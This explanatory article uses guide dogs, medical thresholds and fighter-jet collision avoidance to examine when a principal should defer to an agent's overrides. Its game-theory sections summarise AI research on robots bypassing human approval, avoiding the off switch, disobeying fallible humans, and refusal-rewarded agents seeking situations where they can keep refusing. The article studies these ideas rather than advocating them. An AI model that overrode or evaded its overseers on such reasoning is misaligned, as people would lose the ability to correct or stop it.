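# How a principal learns when an agent's overrides deserve deference

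## What it means for an agent to override its principal

Some animals, robots and computer programs that work for people sometimes act against the instructions they are given. The most familiar example is the guide dog. A blind handler stops at a kerb, listens to the traffic, judges the road clear and says "forward", but the dog does not move. It may have seen a car turning into the side street, or it may have smelled food or been frightened by a lorry that has already gone by. The handler cannot see which, and has to decide whether to wait, search for the reason or repeat the command.

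The handler in this example is the principal, the person an agent serves and takes instructions from. The agent is the animal, robot or program that acts for the principal. The dog's refusal is an override, an agent's act of refusing, blocking or replacing what its principal has told it to do or is doing. A handler who stays on the kerb simply because the dog did is showing deference, which means yielding to an override without first establishing that it is right. A handler who touches a construction barrier and goes around it has not deferred, because the handler has checked and now agrees with the dog.

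Overrides differ in how much control passes to the agent. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) extends the idea of guide dog disobedience to robots and AI systems and ranks it on a scale of autonomy. A dog that refuses to cross the road ranks lower than one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle, because the second dog briefly steers them both. Mirsky's hypothetical machines vary in the same way. A robotic vacuum cleaner refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path, while a surgical robot interrupts a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding.

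### How a guide dog team divides its work

Guide dog schools divide travel into orientation and mobility. Orientation means knowing one's position and heading relative to landmarks, and mobility means moving safely between them. *Towards Robotic Companions* (Hwang, Jung and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 23 handlers and five professional trainers, describes a partnership in which the handler is responsible for orientation and the dog for mobility.

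According to Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture from an American guide dog school, the handler at a road crossing lines the team up with the road, works out whether a stop sign or a traffic light controls the junction, learns the length of the light cycle and picks the safest moment to say "forward". The dog must take evasive action if a moving car then threatens the team. It may refuse to leave the kerb, stop or back up in the middle of the crossing, or retreat a few steps as a large vehicle turns in front of it. The handler has to choose the moment because, as Guiding Eyes for the Blind's *Guide Dogs 101* explains, dogs cannot read street signs or communicate the colour of a traffic light.

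Each partner therefore has information that the other lacks. The handler knows the destination, the route and how traffic usually moves at the junction, while the dog can see the van. The handler's instructions depend on beliefs that can be badly wrong. One trainer told Hwang and colleagues about a former client who died after ordering her dog to board an underground train that was not there. She had heard a train at a station with several platforms and was sure it was hers.

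*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this imbalance as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is a human, and the follower is an autonomous system that knows more about the hazards. The follower's best strategy prevents harm even when no safe path to the goal exists, and still lets the pair reach the goal when one does. The result assumes that the surroundings never change, but a guide dog works among moving cars. It also assumes that the follower knows more about the hazards, while a handler at the kerb is still trying to judge whether the dog does.

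### Intelligent disobedience

Intelligent disobedience is the trained refusal of an unsafe command. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a description of training at The Seeing Eye, the oldest American guide dog school, gives the examples of commands to cross against traffic and to step off an empty subway platform. The school says the principle sets its training apart from other programmes, but Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on barricades and traffic encounters also describes dogs that learn to disobey when they consider a situation unsafe.

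*Registrations of Assistance Dogs in California for Identification Tags* cites paintings and literature from as early as 79 CE as evidence of dogs guiding blind people, and dates systematic training to the First World War. In 1928 Morris Frank, a co-founder of the guide dog school The Seeing Eye, crossed a dangerous New York street with his dog Buddy in front of onlookers. The school opened in Nashville the following year. Written evidence that guide dogs were taught to refuse commands goes back to at least 1936.

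The fullest early source is a collection of 1938 lectures by Jack Humphrey, the school's head trainer. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, a history based on those lectures, reports that Humphrey wanted a dog to feel a command as a request that its trainer trusted it to carry out if it was safe. Instructors therefore had to follow the dog even into a collision. If the dog failed to stop at a kerb, the instructor stumbled off it, as a blind handler would have. Using sight to avoid the bump would have taught the dog to watch the instructor instead of the obstacle. The lectures are good evidence of what the school taught, but according to the history they idealise what a dog could achieve, and they include no count of how often the dogs refused correctly.

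### Four possible outcomes

Whether an override was right depends on what obeying would have led to. Combined with what the agent actually did, this gives four outcomes.

| | Obeying would have caused harm | Obeying would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overrides | Justified override: the dog stays on the kerb while a quiet electric car turns across the team's path | Wrong override: the dog stays on the kerb although the road is clear |
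| The agent obeys | Missed override: the dog leads the handler out in front of a fast car | Correct obedience: the dog leads the handler across a clear road |

Harm here means harm that the principal would have wanted the agent to prevent. The qualification matters when the principal has knowingly accepted a risk. If an obstacle blocks the whole pavement, Pilot Dogs' *Navigating Obstacles* (2023) leaves it to the handler to decide whether the team can safely step into the road to get past. If the handler decides it can, the dog would be wrong to hold back merely because the way past is in the road, but justified in holding back because of a car the handler had not heard.

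In aviation, a wrong override is called a nuisance activation. An agent's precision is the share of its overrides that are justified. Precision doesn't count missed overrides, so a guide dog that refused only once, in front of a lorry, would have perfect precision even if it had led its handler into danger many times.

Guide dogs can fail to override a command that puts the team in danger. Pilot Dogs warns handlers that dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles can be and that nobody can guarantee a correct response. A trainer told Hwang and colleagues that dogs will stop for an electric car that is very close or turning, but misjudge one that comes from far away or at high speed. Of 17 handlers who discussed overhead obstacles such as branches, only two were confident of avoiding them. Handlers can also cause missed overrides. According to Pilot Dogs, a handler who habitually says "forward"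 while already stepping out gives the dog no time to judge the traffic and teaches it that the handler wants instant obedience.

The table sorts overrides by their results, regardless of the reasons for them. If a dog stops to sniff a lamp post just before a car runs a red light, the stop counts as a justified override. But it was justified only by accident, so the handler would be mistaken to trust the dog much more because of it.

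### Why an agent overrides wrongly

A wrong override can begin with faulty sensing. The agent may detect a hazard that is not there or misjudge a real one, as when a guide dog reacts to a car stopped well short of the crossing as if it were still approaching. Faulty sensing can also cause the agent not to override when it should.

Distraction and fear can make an agent's overrides unreliable even though its senses may be working well. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on managing a working dog cautions that handlers cannot rely on an unfocused guide to decide in the team's interest. Training meant to reduce missed overrides can also increase wrong ones by making a dog too cautious. Pilot Dogs recommends regular practice in refusing unsafe commands, but notes that some dogs become over-aware of traffic and begin to "stick" at kerbs. When this happens, the school advises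 stopping the practice for a few days.

An agent may also perceive everything correctly, stay calm and attentive, and pursue a goal that differs from the principal's. Two handlers told Hwang and colleagues that, while they were on their way somewhere else, their dogs had steered them to a grocery store they often visited. Both had to say "No" firmly and redirect the dog. One trainer explained that handlers often leave this habit uncorrected because on some days they do want to go to the store.

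The possible points of failure are easier to list in a machine. Mirsky sets out five steps for an artificial agent, and an error at any of them could lead to a wrong override. The agent holds standing goals such as the handler's safety, interprets the immediate instruction, infers how the handler means to carry it out, checks that plan against the goals and, if they conflict, proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or refuses. Mirsky recommends that early research assume the agent's and human's objectives fully agree. This is a reasonable simplification for design, but it excludes one cause of wrong overrides, a difference in goals. A competent agent's refusal is evidence about the road if the goals agree, but if they may differ, it might reflect only the agent's goals.

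All these causes can look alike to the principal. "They can't communicate why, but they just stop," one handler told Hwang and colleagues. Pilot Dogs acknowledges that a distracted dog and a dog moving around an obstacle may at first feel very similar through the harness, and that handlers learn to tell them apart with experience. With machines, there may have been no override at all. Mirsky points out that an agent that misinterprets an instruction, or a factory arm that halts because of a faulty motor, can appear disobedient to an onlooker. A justified refusal may feel the same. Handlers who can find no reason for a stop sometimes press on, and Hwang and colleagues heard of people who had tripped off a kerb or fallen into a pool as a result.

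### Trust, compliance and reliance

How readily a principal yields depends partly on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) credits Muir (1987) with the original work on the idea that trust can be too high or too low. Muir held that a human supervisor must learn to match trust to the agent's trustworthiness and use the agent accordingly.

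Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Both have caused practical problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. For example, a handler might sensibly trust a dog's response to turning cars but have little faith in its response to low branches.

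Even well-calibrated trust does not settle whether an agent is right in a particular case. Cancro and colleagues observe that knowing an agent was right 99 per cent of the time in testing does not help a supervisor recognise the one case in a hundred where it is wrong. They therefore treat calibration as something a supervisor does for each decision, whereas Lee and See define it as the match between trust and capability in general. The handler at the kerb needs both a sound general opinion of the dog and some way of judging this particular refusal.

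Trusting an agent when it intervenes also differs from trusting it when it does not. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the first compliance, which means acting on a warning when it comes, and the second reliance, which means going without precautions for as long as no warning comes. (Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any use of automation.) A handler complies by staying on the kerb when the dog refuses to cross, and relies on the dog by stepping out without listening for traffic when it does not refuse.

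Guide dog schools encourage the first far more than the second. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on street crossings advises handlers to assess the road again before repeating the command if the dog seems hesitant, but handlers are also expected to listen to the traffic at every crossing, whatever the dog does.

Compliance depends on how often the agent's refusals are right, and reliance on how often the commands it obeys are safe. Suppose that a handler says "forward" 1,000 times, and that ten of those commands would lead into danger. The dog refuses eight of the ten, and also refuses eight safe commands, so its precision is 8 out of 16, or 50 per cent. It obeys the remaining 984 commands, of which 982, or 99.8 per cent, are safe. Half the refusals would be groundless, and a handler who yielded to them all might well conclude that the dog is a poor judge of traffic, although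 it caught eight dangers out of ten. The 99.8 per cent overstates the dog's judgment, because 99 per cent of the commands were safe to begin with.

### The unseen outcome

No handler could compile those figures from experience alone, because an override that works removes the evidence that it was needed. If the team stays on the kerb, nobody learns what would have happened had it stepped out. Because of this unseen outcome, a justified refusal and a wrong one look much the same afterwards, as the handler is unharmed in both cases. Some hazards do outlast the override, such as a barrier that the handler can touch. But a car drives on, and even a handler who hears it pass cannot be certain that the driver would not have braked. Missed overrides often end in a bump or a fall, so a principal may remember the agent's failures clearly but have to guess at its successes. There are indirect ways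 to check, such as replay, which means running an agent's override rule over recorded activity to see when it would have intervened. Otherwise, the handler can find out only by ignoring the refusal and stepping into the road.

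## How likely an override must be right before yielding makes sense

When a dog refuses a command, its handler can lead the team into danger by insisting when the refusal is justified, or waste time by yielding when it isn't. The handler can rarely be certain whether the refusal is justified, but doesn't need to be. How confident the handler must be before yielding depends on how bad each mistake would be.

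### The yielding threshold

Let p be the chance that an override is justified, H the harm of wrongly insisting and C the cost of wrongly yielding. A principal who insists has a chance p of suffering H, an expected loss of p × H. A principal who yields has a chance 1 − p of paying C, an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Yielding is the better choice when (1 − p) × C is smaller than p × H, which rearranges to:

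p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly insisting and wrongly yielding are equally bad, the principal should yield only to an override that is more likely right than wrong. If wrongly insisting is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to a 1 per cent chance that the agent is right.

Doctors have long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who concluded that a doctor with no further tests available should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm). Benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and harm is how much it hurts a patient who does not. The two formulas are identical when H replaces benefit and C replaces harm.

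Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. The warning applies to overrides because an override counts as justified only if obeying would have led to harm. The probability p therefore already accounts for the chance that an approaching driver would have braked in time, and H has to be the harm of an actual collision. A handler who also discounts H because drivers usually brake will underestimate the danger of insisting.

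H and C depend on what the principal values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the medical formula to account for patients who mind the harms of treatment more, or less, than the illness it prevents. Similarly, a handler on the way to a job interview loses more from a needless wait than one out for a stroll, and can reasonably require a higher p before yielding to the same dog.

People do not seem to arrive at these thresholds by intuition. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when doctors treat suspected tuberculosis. The calculated threshold was about 2 to 3 per cent, yet most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20 to 50 per cent. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by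 withholding treatment. If people generally judge harm from acting more severely than harm from holding back, a handler's intuition may set the threshold for yielding too low, since insisting means acting and yielding usually means standing still.

### Why yielding can pay when most refusals are wrong

In an invented example, one command in 100 is unsafe, and the dog refuses 95 per cent of unsafe commands and 5 per cent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are unsafe and the dog refuses 95 of them. It also refuses 495 of the 9,900 safe commands. Of its 590 refusals, 95 are justified, so p is about 16 per cent.

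Yielding to a dog that is wrong five times out of six still makes sense if H is more than about 5.2 times C (495 divided by 95). At a road crossing, C is a short wait and H is the harm of being hit by a car, so H is far more than 5.2 times C.

The result depends heavily on how common unsafe commands are. In the table, the dog's abilities stay the same and only the share of unsafe commands changes.

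| Unsafe commands | Refusals that are justified | Yielding pays if H is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.47 × C |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 5.2 × C |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 53 × C |

A careful handler, who gives few unsafe commands, will therefore find that a larger share of the dog's refusals are wrong than a careless handler would. If one command in 100 is unsafe, training the dog to refuse every unsafe command would raise p only from 16 to 17 per cent. Cutting the share of safe commands it refuses from 5 to 1 per cent would raise p from 16 to 49 per cent.

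The same arithmetic applies to collision warnings in cars. According to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate can still give mostly false warnings because collisions are rare. Drivers also dislike false warnings. The threshold formula treats each override separately, so it leaves out the possibility that a principal will tire of yielding and eventually ignore an agent that is still worth heeding.

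In practice, the principal has to estimate p mainly from a record of the agent's past overrides, which a later section covers.

### When a check beats both yielding and insisting

A principal can often look for the reason before deciding. Suppose that checking involves a loss of k and always reveals whether the override is justified, so the principal makes neither mistake. Checking beats insisting when k is less than p × H, and beats yielding when k is less than (1 − p) × C. Both conditions hold when p lies between k/H and 1 − k/C.

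The check is worth most when p is at the yielding threshold, because the principal then has no reason to prefer either yielding or insisting. Its value there is C × H/(C + H), and a check whose downside is greater than this is never worth making.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dog stops on the pavement, possibly because of a low branch. The handler loses 200 points by walking into a branch, 10 by taking a needless detour and 2 by feeling for the branch. If p is 16 per cent, as before, the expected loss is 32 points for insisting, 8.4 for yielding and 2 for checking. Checking is the best choice for any p between 1 and 80 per cent.

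Suppose the dog refuses at the same rates as before over 10,000 commands. A handler who ignores every refusal loses 20,000 points. One who always yields loses 5,950, including 1,000 from the five branches the dog misses. One who checks every refusal loses 2,180. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes a similar comparison for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect faults. It weighs each one's misses and false alarms by how serious they are and how often faults occur.

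Most checks are fallible. De Rooij and colleagues describe the medical version, in which a doctor can order an imperfect test before deciding whether to treat. The test has a sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, and a specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Translated to overrides, with Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, a check can improve the decision only if p lies between these two limits:

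- lower limit: (1 − Sp) × C / [(1 − Sp) × C + Se × H]
- upper limit: Sp × C / [Sp × C + (1 − Se) × H]

The check is a waste of effort below the lower limit, where the principal should insist even if the check finds a hazard, and above the upper limit, where the principal should yield even if it finds none.

Suppose that the handler's outstretched hand finds 80 per cent of low branches, and that in 10 per cent of harmless cases it brushes against something that feels like one. A free check is then worth making if the chance that the dog is right is between about 0.6 and 18 per cent. The dog's 16 per cent is within that range, but checking and acting on the result only reduces the expected loss from 8.4 points, for simply yielding, to 7.3. Most of the remaining loss comes from branches that the hand misses. Since making the check adds 2 points to the loss and saves only 1.1, the handler should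 yield without it.

de Rooij and colleagues give the same warning about medical tests that are expensive or harmful. A check at a kerb can be harmful too, if it means leaning into the road or spending seconds that the team does not have. A later section deals with checks under time pressure.

### When the principal has other evidence

When the principal already knows something that bears on the override, the easiest way to combine the evidence is to use odds. If one command in 100 is unsafe, the odds that a command is unsafe are 1 to 99. The dog in the example refuses 95 per cent of unsafe commands and 5 per cent of safe ones, so a refusal is 19 times as likely when the command is unsafe. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 99, or 16 per cent, as before. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, by how many times as likely that evidence is when the command is unsafe as when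 it is safe.

Suppose the handler on the pavement has already reached out and felt nothing. A reach finds nothing in 20 per cent of cases with a branch and 90 per cent of cases without one, so this result multiplies the odds that the dog is right by two ninths. The chance that the dog is right falls from 16 to 4.1 per cent. That is below the yielding threshold of 10/210, or 4.8 per cent, so the handler should walk on. If the handler had felt something, the chance would have risen to 61 per cent.

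Evidence this weak would not justify stepping into the road. If being hit by a car is 10,000 times as bad as a needless wait, yielding makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.01 per cent. To justify crossing anyway, the handler would need evidence about 1,900 times as likely on a clear road as on a dangerous one. Hearing no engine is much weaker evidence than that, because some cars are nearly silent.

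Evidence should also be new. A handler listens to the traffic before saying "forward", so the figure of one unsafe command in 100 already reflects a road that sounded clear. Counting the same silence again after the dog refuses would make p too low. Evidence may be related to the dog's own mistakes. If the handler hears a lorry go by just before the dog freezes, the lorry may have frightened the dog, in which case the noise would be a reason to doubt the refusal.

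A principal has the best grounds for insisting when they know something that the agent cannot. A handler might know that the council has closed the street to traffic for the day. If only one command in 10,000 is then unsafe, the same dog's refusal is justified about 0.2 per cent of the time.

### When the override is itself dangerous

In the cases so far, yielding only delays the principal. But a guide dog can also stop halfway across a road, where standing still exposes the team to other traffic. This changes the calculation in two ways.

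C rises, because a wrong override now puts the principal in danger. Suppose a handler loses 200 points by insisting when the dog is right, and 150 by stopping in the road for no reason. The threshold becomes 150/350, or 43 per cent, so a handler whose dog is right 16 per cent of the time should keep walking.

Yielding may also leave some of the danger in place when the override is justified. If stopping for a real car still leaves the team with an expected harm of 100 points, yielding prevents only 100 of the 200. H in the formula has to be the harm that yielding prevents, just as the benefit of treatment in the medical version is the difference between a sick patient's prospects with and without it. The threshold then rises to 150/250, or 60 per cent. If yielding to a justified override would do as much harm as insisting, the principal has no reason to yield.

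A principal may therefore need several thresholds for the same agent. A guide dog's handler can sensibly yield to almost any refusal at the kerb but demand much better evidence before yielding to a halt in mid-crossing.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

The threshold formula takes p as given and does not explain why an agent would be right or wrong. Researchers have used game theory to work out when an agent that wants to help should override its principal. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, by Hornig and Mirsky, presents the model that most closely resembles a guide dog team.

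The leader (the handler) proposes an action, which goes ahead if the follower (the dog) obeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. Each action reaches the goal, harms the leader or is neutral. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal but cannot tell harmful actions from neutral ones. The follower can tell all three apart.

The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores 1 for refusing a harmful action and −1 for refusing any other action. In the version meant for training software agents, it also scores −1 for obeying a harmful action. The follower earns nothing for reaching the goal.

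With only one step to play, the follower refuses harmful actions and obeys all others. According to one sentence in the paper, it also refuses neutral actions, but the paper's formula and payoffs both imply that it obeys them. If an action that reaches the goal is available, the leader proposes it, the follower obeys, and the leader scores 1. Otherwise, the leader scores 0 whatever it proposes, because the follower blocks every harmful action.

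Longer games introduce what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, which are sets of situations where no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the same set. The leader is safe there but never reaches the goal. The follower scores a point each time it refuses a harmful action that the leader unknowingly proposes. Rewarding an agent for its refusals therefore gives it a reason to prefer situations where it can keep refusing.

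Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can prevent this by proposing goal-reaching actions whenever they are available. The follower loses a point each time it refuses one, so it does better to obey. Working backwards from the last step, they derive the earlier result that the pair reaches the goal whenever a safe route exists. If no safe route exists, the pair starts in a safety trap and stays there.

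Hornig and Mirsky also conclude that the leader can trust the follower to prevent harm. But the follower in their game never mistakes a safe action for a harmful one, and its best strategy is to refuse only harmful actions, so every refusal is justified. In the yielding rule, p is then 1 and the principal should always yield. The game leaves out the handler's problem, which is that the dog might be wrong. They acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes and that a faulty follower could obey a harmful command. A faulty follower could also refuse the only safe route, and a leader who trusted it completely would never find out that the refusal was wrong.

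The follower's choice between obeying and disobeying also leaves out a milder intervention, which is to propose an alternative. Mirsky describes a guide robot that could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but recognises that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely manage, so it immediately proposes another route. The handler loses little by accepting a good alternative even if the original route was safe, so C is small and the robot needs less evidence in its favour.

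### When an agent should leave the decision to the human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a human stop it. The robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value to the human, U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off.

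A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting gives the human the good outcomes without the bad ones. Suppose the robot believes the action has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 (the numbers are again invented). Acting at once is worth 4 points on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human will stop the action in the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

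The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. In the same example, waiting would be worse than acting if the human chose wrongly more than about 36 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might err. Sometimes that is desirable, as when an autonomous car is driving a toddler to preschool. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a robot can be certain and mistaken, and they conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident about what people value and ineffective if it has too little confidence.

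Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not wait. It might not value learning what the human wants, or it might be unsure that the human's response will reveal their real preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, and the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, whereas in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model the incentive comes from the agent's uncertainty about the human's preferences.

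The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which isn't true at the kerb, where only the dog can see the car. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives each side private information. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code (for version 1.0) or modern code (for version 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

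| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code can do little damage, and the person now knows that any request for approval concerns modern code. The best arrangement has the assistant sometimes bypassing the person, even though both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

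Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, letting that side make every decision loses nothing. A guide dog team seldom fits this condition, since the handler knows the route and the dog sees the traffic. When each side knows something the other doesn't, the effects of adding information are hard to predict. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the exact version raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but makes the assistant wait less often. Letting the assistant send the person a limited message can also make the assistant wait less.

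These results hold for a single decision where asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also note that the shared payoff may not capture everything the person cares about, so an assistant that maximises it by avoiding the off switch could still be a concern.

### When the agent misjudges what the principal wants

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a human who knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. The robot infers the human's preferences from the orders and chooses what to do. The researchers measure its obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the extra value it produces compared with a robot that follows every order.

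"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning that the human always gives the order that best serves their own preferences. When the human is fallible, a robot that infers preferences correctly can do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it eventually follows an order only when that order is the best available. Disobedience eventually gains more when the human chooses worse, but the gain takes longer to appear because poor orders reveal less about what the human wants.

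This advantage depends on the robot having a suitable model of the human. Milli and colleagues simulated a human whose preferences depend on a fixed set of features of each action, then tested robots that had the wrong features in their models. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that followed every order. A robot whose model was missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had followed every order.

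A guide robot's model of its handler might, for example, include speed and safety but omit the handler's preference for quiet streets. When the handler orders a detour along a quiet street, the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrides it. Wrong overrides of this kind will cluster around orders that reflect preferences the model omits. A handler who knows that an order reflects an unusual preference should therefore assign a lower p to an override of that order than the robot's general record suggests.

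Misjudging how often the human makes mistakes can be less serious. Milli and colleagues show that a robot using maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far, behaves the same way even if it assumes the wrong error rate for the human. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection, so they suggest that a simpler method may be safer.

They also found a way for a robot to detect features missing from its model. A maximum likelihood robot that has seen only one order should almost always agree with it, because some set of preferences will nearly always make that order the best choice. If the robot often disagrees with single orders, its model probably cannot represent what the human wants. In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking how many it would have agreed with, taking each one alone. If there were too few, it kept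 obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But a robot that fails the check obeys every later order, including those it should refuse.

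## Restricting overrides to clear emergencies

A designer can make an agent's overrides easier to trust by forbidding them until almost no safe alternative remains. That situation rarely arises when nothing is wrong, so an override gives the principal strong evidence of danger.

Suppose fighter pilots make 10,000 low passes over hills, and ten would end in a crash without help (the numbers are invented). A safety system that takes control five seconds before the last chance to pull up might prevent all ten crashes but also interrupt 500 passes where the pilot was about to pull up anyway. Only about 2 per cent of its overrides would be justified. A system that waits until the last second or so might prevent nine crashes and interrupt one safe pass, so 90 per cent of its overrides would be justified.

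The early system looks better when each override is judged separately, because one more crash is far worse than 499 more interruptions. But pilots annoyed by the interruptions can turn the system off, and then all ten crashes happen. The late system lets one crash through but gives pilots little reason to turn it off.

The evidence is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of the time left. If the system's map shows a hill that isn't there, the system will intervene at the last second to prevent a crash that would not have happened.

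### How Auto-GCAS takes control and gives it back

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on US Air Force F-16 fighter jets applies this rule to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it. The pilot may have blacked out under high acceleration, lost track of which way is up, or forgotten the ground while concentrating on a target. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths.

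*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how Auto-GCAS works. The system uses inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. It projects the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the nearby ground built from the map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft has escaped the threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one rescue in which the system rolled an F-16 upright after a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre.

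Development took 30 years. The first version, begun in 1984, measured height above the ground with a radar altimeter and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. Engineers added the terrain map in the early 1990s. When US funding ran out in 1996, the team found a partner in Sweden. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents, and a study of fighter and attack aircraft then found that numerous ground warning systems had not changed the rate of crashes into the ground. It concluded that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on the newer F-35 in 2019.

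### The nuisance budget

The designers gave Auto-GCAS three principles, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last, so where the principles conflict, the designers would rather the system fail to prevent a crash than endanger or obstruct a pilot who is flying safely.

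To satisfy the second principle, the designers had to find out how late an intervention must come for pilots not to mind it. Earlier efforts had measured this as a height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team measured it as time. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had felt at that moment, so the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

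Pilots would accept a recovery only if it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when an aggressive recovery would still miss the ground. This interval is the nuisance budget. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 375 metres in that time. The budget is the same for every type of aircraft because an aircraft's agility already determines when its last chance to recover comes.

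The 1.5-second budget also limited how inaccurate the system could be. Auto-GCAS starts its recovery slightly early to allow for errors in its map, its sensors and its prediction of the recovery, and all those allowances together have to fit within the budget. With a cruder map, the designers would have had to choose between a system that interrupted safe flying and one that sometimes pulled up too late.

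A warning cannot meet the same standard. Previous work had shown that even pilots who understand the situation need at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A warning that allows for those two seconds comes at least half a second before the nuisance budget begins, so pilots will find it too early. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance, and that the recovery has to be automatic. Taking control lets the system wait longer because it doesn't have to leave time for the pilot to react, even though it sounds more intrusive than a warning.

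The flights also help explain why an activation is good evidence of danger. The threshold is based on how attentive pilots behaved when they knew the ground was ahead. If an aircraft passes that threshold without pulling up, its pilot probably hasn't noticed the ground or can't respond.

### What the pilot still controls

A pilot can't evaluate an activation in 1.5 seconds, so they have to decide beforehand whether to defer. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that pilots can turn Auto-GCAS on or off during operations. Defence Blog adds that the system has a pilot override. A pilot who leaves the system on and does not use the override has deferred in advance to every activation.

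Pilots get some notice of an activation from two chevrons on the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. The chevrons move toward each other as the aircraft approaches a possible crash, so an alert pilot can anticipate the activation and pull up first. Unlike with a warning alone, recovery does not depend on the pilot's reaction, since the system will recover the aircraft anyway.

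The chevrons may also help a pilot judge the system without waiting for an override. On any low pass, the pilot can compare the chevrons' movement with the view of the ground ahead. If the chevrons began to close over a flat plain, the pilot would have reason to suspect an error in the map. A guide dog handler gets no comparable signal when the dog obeys.

### Whether pilots trust it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots first answered an online survey about their attitudes and experiences. The interviews lasted 20 to 60 minutes, and the researchers searched the transcripts for common themes.

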